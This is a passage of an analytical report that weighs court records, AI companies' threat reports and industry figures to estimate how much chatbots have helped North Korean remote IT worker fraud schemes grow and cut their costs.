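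The address count is uncertain too. The department describes the Texas homes as "known or suspected" farms, but North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026), which reprints the local prosecutors' announcement, says they all operated as farms. If ten of the 40 homes had held no devices, the other 30 would have averaged 6.2 each, almost the same as in June 2025. The device count may also change, since Tom's Hardware's *FBI shuts down over 40 North Korean laptop farms* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, puts it at more than 200.

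An FBI official in Dallas said that each seized laptop "potentially represents one company". Counting laptops is a fair way to count the jobs a raid interrupts, if remote-access devices are excluded. It doesn't work for comparing a raid with a prosecution, because a raid catches the jobs in progress on one day and an indictment covers every company over several years. The Wangs' facilitators hosted hundreds of computers, but the searches recovered little more than 70 devices.

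The Texas devices can't be added to Bostelle and Pena's case either. The department announced both on the same day but didn't answer when Greig asked whether they were linked.

### Which schemes reach a court, and when

Court records include a scheme only if someone catches it. In October 2026 the FBI warned that hundreds of fraudulent workers may still be inside American companies, according to 95.5 WSB's *FBI seizes nearly 200 laptops in North Korean remote work scheme* (2026). The teams that haven't been caught may be more careful and better at using AI. If so, the cases would understate both the size of the scheme and how much AI has helped it. But if heavy use of AI leaves patterns that help investigators find a team, the cases could overstate how much AI has helped.

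Some schemes that the authorities catch never reach a court. Tom's Hardware reports that agents closed the Texas farms without waiting for charges and had made no arrests there. Unless charges follow, researchers will have no plea or sentencing papers from the largest set of searches in the table to use in working out revenue or dates.

The cases that reach court do so late. SecurityWeek's *US Targets North Korea's Illicit Funds* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged Chapman in May 2024, seven months after the search of her house, and she was sentenced more than a year later. Knoot was sentenced 33 months after the search in his case. The Georgia men pleaded guilty three years after their scheme ended. The newest conduct in any of the eight cases dates from about July 2025, so these records contain nothing about what teams have done with the much stronger models released since. Where the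 dates are known, charges came within about 15 months of a scheme's end, and guilty pleas between 11 and 36 months after it. At that pace, prosecutors would bring charges over a scheme that ended in December 2026 by early 2028, and guilty pleas would come between late 2027 and late 2029.

Prosecutors can also reach facilitators far more easily than workers. Everyone in the table who has pleaded guilty or been sentenced is a facilitator. Most of the workers are in China or Russia, where American police can't arrest them, and the two North Koreans charged alongside Prince are fugitives. The Justice Department also targets facilitators deliberately, through an initiative launched in March 2024 that gives priority to shutting down laptop farms and prosecuting the people who host them (Justice Department, 2025).

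A search of a facilitator's home produces laptops, shipping labels and payroll records, which are good evidence of device hosting and payment, but the résumés and interview preparation are mostly on computers abroad. A court case can show how many companies hired someone and sometimes how long the jobs lasted. It rarely shows how many applications or interviews it took to get those jobs, and a chatbot would probably help most at those stages.

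Prosecutors have little reason to say whether workers used AI. To prove wire fraud, they must show that the defendant took part in a scheme to get money by deception and that the scheme used electronic communications. It makes no legal difference whether a false résumé came from a chatbot, a freelancer or a template. The FBI knew by May 2024 that facilitators were helping workers buy access to AI models, and at least three of the schemes in the table were still running that summer. The announcements of those cases don't mention AI either, so the omission isn't evidence that the workers weren't using it.

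## What AI companies' misuse reports show

Court records contain almost nothing about the workers' use of AI, but AI companies can read some of what the workers type into their chatbots. The companies' threat reports are therefore the best evidence of what the workers use AI for, though they are much weaker evidence of what the workers gain from it.

### What an AI company can observe

An AI company can see a user's prompts, the model's answers, when the account was active and which network it connected from. One account may show several stages of a placement, while an email provider or a job site would see only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) calls this a "unique vantage point", because the same user often brings a chatbot several tasks, from fixing code to writing social media posts.

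An AI company can't see what happens outside the chat. A user who asks for interview answers may go on to fail the interview, or a colleague may attend it instead. If the same account later contains an employer's code and messages from co-workers, somebody probably got a job. But the company still can't tell whether it was the person who prepared for the interview, or what the employer thought of the work. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for propaganda campaigns. It can't see what happens after a campaign goes live, so it relies on outside research to find out.

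Workers may also use AI that the company doesn't run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that people behind these operations may use different models for different steps. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky used AI tools on its own machines to avoid monitoring, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter* (August 2026). A worker who sends few requests to one chatbot may rarely use AI or may mostly use other AI tools.

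The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Resellers matter because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, where most of the workers live. Anthropic also found that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. A worker in China could have used Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic would have seen only one of Moonshot's fake accounts.

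### Anthropic's August 2025 case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains the most detailed public description of the workers' requests. Anthropic first found accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then more by exchanging information privately with other organisations. Anthropic describes the number of accounts as large but doesn't give a figure.

| Type of activity | Share of Claude use |
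|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (the servers and data behind it) | 3% |

Anthropic reports that about 80% of the operators' use of Claude was consistent with someone already holding a job. It also describes operators who used Claude to invent work histories, tailor résumés, get help during live coding tests and reply to colleagues.

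These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain whether it counted messages, conversations or something else. The four categories add up to 100%, but none is for résumés, emails or translation, even though Anthropic describes help with writing as essential to the operators. It must have either left those requests out or counted them under another category.

A stage's share of use is also a poor measure of how much AI helped at that stage. If a worker used Claude equally every day, an 80% share for employment would mean four months of employment for each month of job-hunting. The share would be the same even if the worker needed Claude to pass the interview and hardly needed it afterwards.

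Anthropic's main conclusion goes well beyond the percentages. It writes that the operators "do not appear to be able to write code", fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude, yet hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which Anthropic thinks probably limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argues that Claude and other models have "effectively removed this constraint". It adds that each operator can now probably hold several jobs at once, which would have been impossible without AI.

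If all of this is right, the uplift could be very large. North Korea could put almost anyone with an internet connection to work, and the size of the scheme would no longer depend on how many people its universities train.

### Could the workers do the job without Claude?

Anthropic infers from the kind of questions the operators asked that they lack skill. Its examples include questions about how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a smiling emoticon means. Anthropic labels these examples as simulated, so readers can't tell how closely they follow the real prompts or how typical they are.

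Some of these questions would be strange coming from a trained engineer, but asking Claude for help doesn't show that someone needed it. A good website developer may never have used Go, and many competent programmers ask a chatbot for code they could write themselves because it saves time. The emoticon question suggests unfamiliarity with online slang, which has little to do with programming.

Skilled workers who ask for less help are also harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has two weak programmers who each send 50 requests a day and eight strong ones who each send five. The weak programmers make up a fifth of the team but send 71% of its requests, so an investigator who read a random sample of those requests would greatly overestimate the share of weak programmers. The investigator might also never notice the strong programmers, since their requests would look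 like any other user's.

Some of the accounts may belong to hired freelancers. OpenAI found probable contractors among the users it banned in 2025, and the cell that Nisos tracked sometimes paid outsiders to do the daily work. A freelancer's weak coding would reflect whom the teams can hire cheaply, so it wouldn't be evidence that the state had stopped needing trained workers.

The evidence for the Fortune 500 jobs came from what Anthropic calls "public reporting", not from Claude. Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025), an example of such reporting from that summer, describes the schemes as "plaguing nearly every Fortune 500 company". That description could include companies that received fake applications and rejected them. Anthropic also publishes nothing that connects the people who asked beginners' questions with the people who held those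 jobs. A weak programmer who did hold one may not have been the person who passed the interview, since some teams send a fluent colleague or a stand-in and hand the job over afterwards.

The claim about training needs different evidence, such as shorter courses or a larger intake of less qualified workers, and Anthropic offers none. Training was never an absolute limit, because by 2022 the teams were already subcontracting some of their software development to foreign freelancers. A team short of programmers could hire freelancers, and AI may mainly have made it cheaper to make up for the shortage.

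Holding several jobs at once also seems to have been possible before chatbots. Workers using the three identities in the Georgia case got jobs at about 32 companies in just over three years. If those jobs lasted five to ten months, as Chapman's seem to have, each identity was used for one to three jobs at a time. Several workers may have shared an identity, so this doesn't prove that one person did all the work, but Anthropic would need to show that one person couldn't have done it without a chatbot.

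In a joint alert in July 2026, the FBI and its partner governments described the workers very differently. They wrote that the workers "often possess high-level skills" and are looking for jobs in a wider range of areas, including mobile apps and blockchain software. Some may also earn foreign currency with automated trading systems they built themselves.

The alert doesn't settle the question either, because the governments don't explain how or when they assessed the workers' skills, and someone who codes with AI can look highly skilled to an employer. The word "often" also allows for many weaker workers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the scheme employs thousands of people and Anthropic may have found the least skilled part of a mostly well-trained workforce.

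Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes something in between. Microsoft has seen workers use AI to answer technical questions and produce code to meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". For example, a capable web developer might now accept a job in a programming language they have never used. This would explain both the basic questions about particular tools and the wider range of jobs in the alert. It is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, although nobody has published a test of what the workers can do without AI.

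The dispute matters because it bears on how AI helps the state. If Anthropic is right, AI lets the state use workers it otherwise couldn't, but if the workers were already skilled, AI mostly saves them time.

### OpenAI's two cases

OpenAI was much more cautious about identifying its users. In its February 2025 report, it described banning dozens of accounts that were "potentially used" for a fraudulent hiring scheme. OpenAI couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities, but connected them to North Korea because their behaviour matched tactics that Microsoft and Google had attributed to a scheme potentially linked to the country.

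These users wrote résumés and cover letters for invented applicants, then created more personas to act as their references. They drafted posts to recruit people who would lend an identity or host a laptop. They generated answers to interview questions, though OpenAI didn't see them use its voice tools. After apparently getting jobs, they asked for help with code, messages to colleagues, and excuses for avoiding video calls or working odd hours.

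OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes several further campaigns involving two types of user, core operators and probable contractors. The core operators tried to automate résumé writing and looked into building tools to track applications. They also wrote what looked like job advertisements for contractors in different parts of the world. The probable contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write messages asking the core operators about pay. Some evidence suggested that people in Africa were posing as job applicants.

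OpenAI again couldn't establish the account users' location or nationality, and called their behaviour "consistent with" North Korean schemes. News coverage can easily lose this caution. Axios used "linked to" North Korean fraud in its headline, but wrote in its first sentence only that the accounts "appear to be tied" to it. Anthropic presented the operators it described in August 2025 as North Korean without saying how confident it was, though it gives confidence levels for several of the groups in its September 2026 report.

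The users in OpenAI's first report created personas by hand, while those in the second had partly automated their résumés. This may reflect rapid progress, or OpenAI may have found different teams the second time.

The June case may help explain why teams are hiring more outsiders even though they have AI. The core operators used ChatGPT to recruit outsiders, who then used it to get more work done. If AI makes outsiders easier to recruit and more productive, a team may want more of them.

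OpenAI also points out that by using ChatGPT at every step, the teams exposed every step to OpenAI, which passed information to other companies and the authorities. An estimate of uplift should subtract any jobs the teams lost as a result, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they lost any.

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on earlier reports about the scheme, so the companies' findings aren't independent. Investigators who search for a known pattern will mostly find people who fit it, and they could all miss a team that uses AI in a new way or hardly uses it at all. Agreement between the companies is therefore weaker evidence than separate discoveries would be.

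### When the workers began to use AI

The earliest official mention of AI in the scheme appears to be the FBI's May 2024 notice about American facilitators' services. Microsoft also first observed the workers using AI in 2024, according to its report *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's label for them.

Both dates are only when someone noticed AI use. Some workers must have started before the FBI listed buying AI access as an established service, so adoption probably began in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Chapman's scheme ended in the middle of that period, so its last year can't safely count as either "before AI" or "after AI".

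The notice also helps explain why attribution is so difficult. If a facilitator in the United States buys the subscription, the AI company may see an American customer with an American bank card. That would be consistent with OpenAI's inability to determine its users' nationality, although the company doesn't report who paid for the accounts it banned.

### What the 2026 reports add

The most relevant new material comes from Microsoft. Its March 2026 report describes workers asking AI for lists of names that suit a particular nationality and for summaries of the skills in job advertisements. They used face-swapping software to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. They sometimes used slightly altered versions of one AI-generated photo for several personas. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected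 with the scheme, but these may not all be accounts with AI services, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's "dozens".

In October 2026 Microsoft ranked North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Microsoft put Jasper Sleet in the top stage, for groups that have built AI into their whole workflow, but still judges that people direct the operations.

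This scale measures AI adoption, so a group could reach the top without winning any extra jobs. The best evidence of speed in Microsoft's report concerns a different group, Onyx Sleet, which tricks people into opening malicious files. Microsoft found more than 100 of the group's decoy documents, and their creation times showed that it had produced dozens within minutes. Creation times on the workers' résumés could provide similar evidence of how fast they write applications, but not of how many succeed.

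Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines information from its Gemini models with investigations of break-ins, which could reveal what an attacker did after leaving the chat. Google's findings so far are more useful for understanding hacking than employment fraud. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that attackers achieved "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The North Korean example in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* is a group that used Gemini to profile valuable targets in preparation for spying.

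Anthropic's September 2026 report contains no case of North Korean remote workers, although it covers scams and fraud from December 2025 to August 2026. The workers may still have been using Claude, since Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report and had already written about this scheme. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, is about two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

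The most detailed public evidence of the workers' prompts is therefore more than a year old. Current models can complete much longer programming tasks than models could in August 2025, so a worker may now delegate whole assignments instead of asking for help with each step. The percentages in Anthropic's table could be very different today.

OpenAI also describes AI misuse in general less dramatically than Anthropic describes this scheme. In a later update, OpenAI found that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods and weren't gaining new capabilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That finding covers many kinds of misuse, so the IT workers could be an exception, but it is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting that AI has replaced years of training.

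### Grading the evidence

The reports provide strong evidence of use, weak evidence of reliance and almost no evidence of uplift.

| Claim | What would prove it | What the companies have published | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: the workers ask AI for help | Prompts from accounts that belong to the scheme | Detailed cases from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft's observations | Strong, with some doubt about who the users were |
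| Reliance: the workers would do worse if they lost AI | Their results before and after losing it | The kinds of questions they asked | Weak |
| Uplift: the workers achieve more than they would have without AI | Their results with AI, and a credible estimate for the same people without it | Neither | Almost none |

There is evidence that AI was used at every stage of the fraud except payment, where there is little beyond contractors' messages about their wages. Doubts about the users' nationality don't weaken this evidence much, because even if some of OpenAI's users were ordinary fraudsters, Microsoft and the FBI both report that North Korean workers use AI.

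To help show how much users rely on AI, the companies could publish what happened after they banned an account, such as whether the user came back and how soon. Anthropic has described one such case, from a separate North Korean operation that uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers. Anthropic says in its August 2025 report that it banned two of the group's four new accounts in October 2024, before they had sent any prompts, and that the group abandoned the other two. The group went on to develop new malware, and outside researchers counted more than 140 victims. The group clearly didn't need Claude, but it may have used another model, so the case is weak evidence about whether it needed AI.

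Measuring uplift would also require information from employers. An employer knows when it hired and dismissed a worker, and an AI company knows what that worker asked for while employed. If they matched their records, they could see whether heavy users of AI kept their jobs longer. OpenAI similarly writes that assessing the scheme's impact would take "inputs from multiple stakeholders". Someone would still have to estimate how long the workers would have kept their jobs without AI.

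## Estimating the change in scale

Growth in the scheme could mean more applications, more people hired, more companies affected or more money earned, and these can change separately. The cell that Nisos tracked sent about 2,200 applications for each offer, so a team could send far more applications and still get few extra jobs. The number of people hired can differ from the number of companies affected, because a worker can hold jobs at several companies and a company can employ several of the workers. Income also depends on how well each job pays and how long it lasts.

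These quantities are easy to confuse. In 2024 CrowdStrike reported finding North Korean workers or applicants at more than 100 companies. VentureBeat reported this as more than 100 "covert team members" placed in companies, but CrowdStrike had counted companies, not people.

No organisation publishes all four figures. The closest public ones come from Amazon, the identity-management company Okta, CrowdStrike and the U.S. Treasury.

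| Quantity | Closest public figure | Period | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,800+ applicants blocked | Since April 2024 | Amazon's own recruitment |
| First interviews | 6,500+ at 5,000+ companies | About four years to mid-2025 | 130+ false identities that Okta tracked |
| People hired | 320+ cases of fraudulent employment | July 2024 – June 2025 | CrowdStrike's investigations |
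| Companies affected | 320+ | July 2024 – June 2025 | CrowdStrike's investigations |
| Money earned | Nearly $800 million | 2024 | The whole scheme, as estimated by the Treasury |

### Applications and interviews

Amazon's figures come from a LinkedIn post by its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, he wrote that attempts had risen by 27% per quarter in 2025. eNCA's *Amazon says blocked 1,800 North Koreans from applying for jobs* describes a rise of nearly a third over the past year. Four quarterly rises of 27% would compound to about 160%, which is far more than a third.

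Amazon counts the applicants it recognises and blocks. Its software looks for links to nearly 200 "high-risk institutions" and for anomalies across applications, and staff check the results. Better screening would raise the count even if North Korea sent the same number of applications. The count also covers a tiny part of the scheme. The Nisos cell alone sent about 1,800 applications every three days.

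Okta's data are more useful because they follow the workers across many employers. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) links more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews, or about 50 per identity. CyberScoop reports that the data cover four years.

Most of the 5,000 companies in this sample interviewed a fraudulent candidate but didn't hire one. Conant and Tilley estimate that at most 10% of candidates reached a follow-up interview, though they are less confident in this figure than in the number of first interviews. If the 10% applies to all 6,500 interviews, at most 650 led to another, or at most five per identity. The workers in Chapman's scheme, most of which predated ChatGPT, got jobs at between four and five companies per stolen identity. The samples are too different to compare precisely, but there is no sign in Okta's figures that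 workers now get more jobs per identity than they used to.

It is also unclear how typical the 130 identities are. Okta calls them a small sample and says its data probably overrepresent American companies. It declined to tell The Record how it compiled the data, saying it didn't want to alert the workers.

### The spread to other industries and occupations

About half of the organisations in Okta's sample were outside the technology sector, and 27% were outside the United States. Most of the jobs were still in software development, but Conant and Tilley also found applications for work in payroll, bookkeeping and payment processing.

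In August 2026, the security firm Huntress described three investigations, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). One, in February, involved three suspected North Koreans at an Australian healthcare company. The other two, in August, involved a worker at a financial services firm and a sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier.

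Three investigations can show that the scheme has reached a new kind of employer, but not how often this happens. The healthcare case may not involve a new occupation, since healthcare companies also employ programmers. In Okta's sample, most of the healthcare interviews were for work on things such as mobile apps and electronic records. The sales and marketing employee is the clearest example of a worker outside IT.

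AI could have made that move easier, because fluent English matters a great deal in marketing. But the teams also had other reasons to look for new kinds of work. Conant and Tilley suggest that greater awareness among American technology companies may have pushed workers towards other industries and countries. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, reported that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said American police action was driving the workers towards Europe.

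### How much of CrowdStrike's 220% is real growth?

The best-known growth figure comes from CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025). The company reported that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies between July 2024 and June 2025, up 220% from the previous year. CrowdStrike finds such workers mainly by monitoring its customers' computers and logins, so the figure covers only companies where it detected them. Gerut presented it as growth in the total number of companies that hired North Korean developers, but that total is unknown.

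CrowdStrike attributes the growth to the workers' use of AI "at every stage" of getting and keeping a job. Investigators saw workers search for face-swapping software and use chatbots to answer colleagues, and CrowdStrike cites OpenAI and Google for much of its other evidence. This evidence shows that the workers used AI, but not that AI caused the growth, and CrowdStrike doesn't compare workers who used AI with workers who didn't.

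An increase of 220% makes the count 3.2 times as large, which fits a rise from 100 to 320. The 100 comes from CrowdStrike's *2024 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers July 2023 to June 2024 and describes workers "applying to, or actively working at," more than 100 companies. If 20 of those companies had received only applications, the number that hired a worker would have quadrupled, from 80 to 320. However, CrowdStrike said on its podcast at the time that it had told more than 100 companies they had hired these workers, so perhaps few of them had received only applications.

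Several other changes could have raised the count without any help from AI.

Part of the increase may reflect more searching. CrowdStrike responded to its first case in April 2024, nine months into the first year. Using clues from a single incident, its investigators found more than 30 other affected customers within two days. They therefore had at most three months to search in the first year and twelve in the second. If they could find only new hires, this difference alone would have quadrupled the count.

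But they also found people who had been in their jobs since early 2023, and this backlog raised the first year's total. Suppose workers win ten jobs a month at the companies CrowdStrike monitors, and each job lasts five months. Investigators who start in April find 50 jobs already in progress and 30 new ones by the end of June, a total of 80. Over the next twelve months they find 120, or 1.5 times as many. If each job lasts ten months, they find 130 in the first year and 120 in the second, so the count falls slightly, to 0.92 times its earlier level. (Five to ten months is the range that Chapman's case suggests.)

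CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew by 23% in the year to January 2025, according to its financial results. Its number of customers probably grew by less, since existing customers also bought more products. Those products may have helped CrowdStrike see more of what happened inside each company.

CrowdStrike developed more than 20 ways of searching for these workers during its first investigation, and the FBI published a warning in May 2024. Investigators could probably recognise a larger share of the workers after that, but there is no public estimate of how much larger.

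**More workers.** North Korea may have assigned more people to the scheme. There is no reliable annual headcount to show whether it did.

The table shows the calculation for two possible combinations. The first two rows draw on CrowdStrike's revenue growth and the search dates, while the figures for attribution and workers are invented.

| | Mostly real growth | Mostly better counting |
|---|---|---|
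| More customers | × 1.05 | × 1.23 |
| More searching | × 0.92 | × 1.5 |
| Better attribution | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| More workers | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| All four combined | × 1.06 | × 3.04 |
| Remaining growth, out of × 3.2 | × 3.0 | × 1.05 |

After allowing for these four changes, the remaining growth could be threefold or only 5%. Both columns are consistent with what CrowdStrike has published.

Even the remaining growth isn't all due to AI. Employers may have advertised more remote jobs, and teams were hiring more outsiders. Faster dismissals can also increase the number of companies affected. A group of workers who always hold 100 jobs will need 120 new jobs a year if each lasts ten months, but 300 if each lasts four. The number of companies affected would be 2.5 times as high, even though the workers held no more jobs at a time and earned no more money. This may have happened among CrowdStrike's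 customers, because by mid-2024 CrowdStrike was warning some of them within days of a hire.

The comparison also uses the wrong baseline for measuring uplift, because both years came after ChatGPT's release. Even a real threefold increase would reflect, at most, what AI added between one year and the next.

### CrowdStrike's other figures

CrowdStrike's count for the calendar year is hard to reconcile with the 220% figure. CrowdStrike (2025) responded to 304 incidents in 2024 involving Famous Chollima, its name for the group behind the scheme. Nearly 40% of these, or about 120, involved fraudulent employees. The company had already found more than 100 affected companies by the end of June 2024. If each company counted as one incident, there were only about 20 more in the second half of the year. Reaching 320 by June 2025 would then have required about 300 in the first half of 2025, fifteen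 times as many as in the previous six months.

CrowdStrike more likely counted companies and incidents differently, perhaps by treating a group of linked companies as one incident. Yet its 2025 report uses "companies" in one place and "incidents" in another for the same total of 320. The 220% figure may therefore come from comparing two different units.

The newer figures don't resolve this. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Famous Chollima's activity doubled in 2025, but the group also attacks software developers with malicious code, so its total activity is a poor measure of fraudulent hiring.

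CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, attributes 44% of all intrusions at technology companies and 55% of all state-backed intrusions to the group. These shares could rise just because other attackers did less. CrowdStrike's summary of the report gives no new count of infiltrated companies to compare with the 320.

The shares also depend heavily on what CrowdStrike includes. In June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed to the group 47% of state-backed "interactive" intrusions at technology companies, meaning those in which a person operates inside the victim's systems. Criminals seeking money were responsible for 65% of all interactive intrusions there, so the group was responsible for at most about 16%. The later report gives 44%, even though the two periods overlap almost completely (NDTV gives the earlier one as April 2025 to May 2026). The main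 known difference is that the later report also includes automated attacks.

### Revenue estimates

The UN estimated that the scheme had earned $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, according to Gerut. The U.S. Treasury's figure for 2024 is nearly $800 million. That is about a third more than the top of the UN range and more than three times the bottom, so the growth rate is very uncertain even if both estimates are accurate.

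Neither estimate has a published calculation that outsiders could check, and the two may define revenue differently. For example, only one might include the facilitators' share of salaries, or stolen money. The UN range also covers several years before and after ChatGPT's release, including the pandemic, when remote work expanded rapidly. The difference between the two figures therefore can't be used as a before-and-after measure of AI's effect.

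The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's October 2025 report estimates that each worker earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month. At those rates, the scheme would need between 6,700 and 19,000 workers to earn the Treasury's figure of $800 million a year. Depending on pay, a fixed workforce of 6,700 could earn from about $280 million to $800 million a year, which covers most of the UN estimate and reaches the Treasury's figure.

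AI might raise pay per worker by letting people hold more jobs or better-paid ones. To detect this, a researcher would need reliable figures for both revenue and headcount in the same year, and the same figures for an earlier year.

### Where the case for AI is strongest

The case for an AI effect is strongest for the number of applications. A chatbot can write a tailored résumé and cover letter in seconds, and OpenAI found teams trying to automate this work. Conant and Tilley also describe a relatively small number of people sending tailored applications and securing interviews at scale. Teams can send more applications without more laptops or facilitators, which limit the later stages.

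The size of the effect is still unknown. The teams were already reusing templates and bidding for work in bulk in 2022, and Amazon's count begins long after ChatGPT's release. The evidence that AI increased the number of people hired or companies affected is weaker, because CrowdStrike's count could reflect rapid growth or mostly better searching. The evidence that AI increased the money involved is weakest, because uncertainty about pay alone could account for most of the apparent increase.

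Okta may already have the data for a better estimate. Its four-year sample begins in about mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. But its published charts show total interviews, which can rise because more identities were active. If Okta published the number of interviews per active identity in each quarter, researchers could see whether the same kind of false applicant began getting more interviews once chatbots became available. They would still have to allow for changes in hiring. For example, interviews at AI companies have increased markedly since mid-2023, but Conant and Tilley think the workers were probably just responding to job growth there.

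## Estimating the change in cost and labour

AI may have made each job cheaper to win and keep, even if it has helped the teams win few extra jobs. Nobody has published the full cost of a placement, but prosecutors have stated what several facilitators earned, and investigators have found a few teams' internal records.

### What facilitators charge

In the New Jersey case, six facilitators in the United States received at least $696,000, according to the Justice Department's June 2025 announcement of the charges. This is about 14% of the $5 million or more that the scheme brought in. Four other cases allow the same calculation.

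| Case | Scheme ended | Facilitators' fees | Revenue | Fees as a share of revenue | Fees per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia trio | Nov 2022 | $59,347 | $1.28m | 4.6% | About $1,850 |
| Knoot | Aug 2023 | $15,100 | $250,000+ | 6% | About $3,800 |
| Chapman | Oct 2023 | $176,850 | $17m+ | 1% | About $570 |
| Prince (his own fee only) | Aug 2024 | $89,000 | $943,069+ | 9% | About $1,400 |
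| New Jersey | Oct 2024 | $696,000+ | $5m+ | 14% | About $7,000 |

Judges ordered Prince and Knoot to forfeit what the workers had paid them, and the Justice Department gives both amounts. Fortune (2025) reports that the $176,850 judgment against Chapman equals what she charged the workers. The Georgia fees come from the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026).

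The two newest cases have the highest shares, but the facilitators did different work, so this may not mean that outside help is getting more expensive. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang also set up shell companies and moved the money, and the Justice Department says they must forfeit $600,000 that the scheme paid them. If that was all they received, the other four facilitators shared about $96,000, or 2% of revenue, which is much closer to Chapman's 1%.

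Fees can also vary widely within one scheme. The three Georgia men had to forfeit a total of about $1.28 million, the same as the salaries, so each man probably forfeited the pay earned in his name. If so, the fee for Alexander Travis, the soldier, was about 27% of the pay earned in his name, while the other two men's fees were about 1% or less. A difference that large between men doing similar work would hide any gradual change in fees.

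Hosting a laptop is cheap. North Korea Tech's *North Korean programmers used a hosted laptop to freelance online, says FBI* describes a host who received $100 a month for each of four laptops, plus a commission. Chapman's fees averaged about $4,900 a month, or $55 per laptop if she always had 90, and more if she usually had fewer. Hosts may have to compete for customers. In 2023, an unhappy customer had Didenko send a computer from his laptop farm in Virginia to Chapman's in Arizona, according to the Justice Department.

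People who lend their identities can ask for much more. Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance, found recruitment documents in which North Korean workers offer 20% of the earnings to anyone who lets them use a verified freelance account. Heiner writes that this kind of recruitment has become common since 2024.

The FBI's estimate of the government's share leaves only 10 to 15% of the revenue for everyone else, and the New Jersey facilitators alone took about that much. Either their scheme was unusually expensive or the FBI's percentage applies to what remains after facilitators' fees.

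### A cost account for one job

The account below is for a job that pays $8,000 a month for eight months, or $64,000 in total. Some of the prices come from real cases, but the effect of AI on working time is invented.

The worker's time is the hardest item to price, because the state doesn't pay a market wage. The real cost of that time is what the worker could have earned on another job. Members of a cell in Beijing, described below, each brought in about $4,700 a month. Gerut described bosses who demand 14-hour days. If the cell's members worked those hours and took one day off a week, each brought in about $13 an hour.

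| Item | Without AI | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 330 hours, $4,290 | 110 hours, $1,430 | 2,200 per offer, as in the Nisos cell; 9 and 3 minutes each are invented |
| Daily work | 1,280 hours, $16,640 | 960 hours, $12,480 | Invented |
| Identity | $200 | $200 | Highest price per item that the Nisos cell paid |
| Laptop host | $800 | $800 | $100 a month |
| Stand-in for interviews | $500 | $500 | Invented |
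| Payment handling | $3,200 | $3,200 | Invented, 5% of pay |
| AI subscriptions | $0 | $800 | Invented, $100 a month |
| Total | $25,630 | $19,410 | |

In this example, AI cuts the cost of the job by 24% and the hours by a third. But the team's cash payments rise from $4,700 to $5,500, because AI saves the workers' time rather than cash, while the subscriptions add to the payments. An investigator who saw only these payments would conclude that AI had made the job more expensive.

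Saving one minute per application saves about 37 hours per job. The subscriptions would pay for themselves by saving less than two minutes per application, even if they did nothing else. Their price is therefore unlikely to limit a team, although CrowdStrike has seen workers paying premium prices for face-swapping services, according to Fortune (2025). CrowdStrike also thinks face-swapping could plausibly let one operator interview several times for the same job as different people. This might reduce the need for stand-ins, but CrowdStrike gives no count of how often it works.

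There isn't enough evidence to say whether identities have become cheaper. In 2019, the average asking price for a verified account on the freelance site Upwork could exceed $1,300, according to the consumer-research site Comparitech. The Nisos cell later paid $20 to $200 per item. But buyers may pay less than the asking price, and a team may need several of the cheaper items to match one verified account.

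Changing the type of identity the team uses could add more to the cost of a job than AI saves. Suppose better checks force the team to rent a real person's identity for 20% of the pay, or $12,800, instead of buying documents. If the lender also hosts the laptop and passes on the money, the job now costs $28,010 with AI, more than the $25,630 it used to cost without AI. The uplift is still $6,220, because without AI the team would also have to pay the lender, and the job would cost $34,230.

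Some of the saving may also go to the employer. In their July 2026 alert, the FBI and its partner governments list offers to work below the market rate as a warning sign. If AI lets a team work faster, the team can afford to underbid other freelancers, and might then win more contracts while earning less from each.
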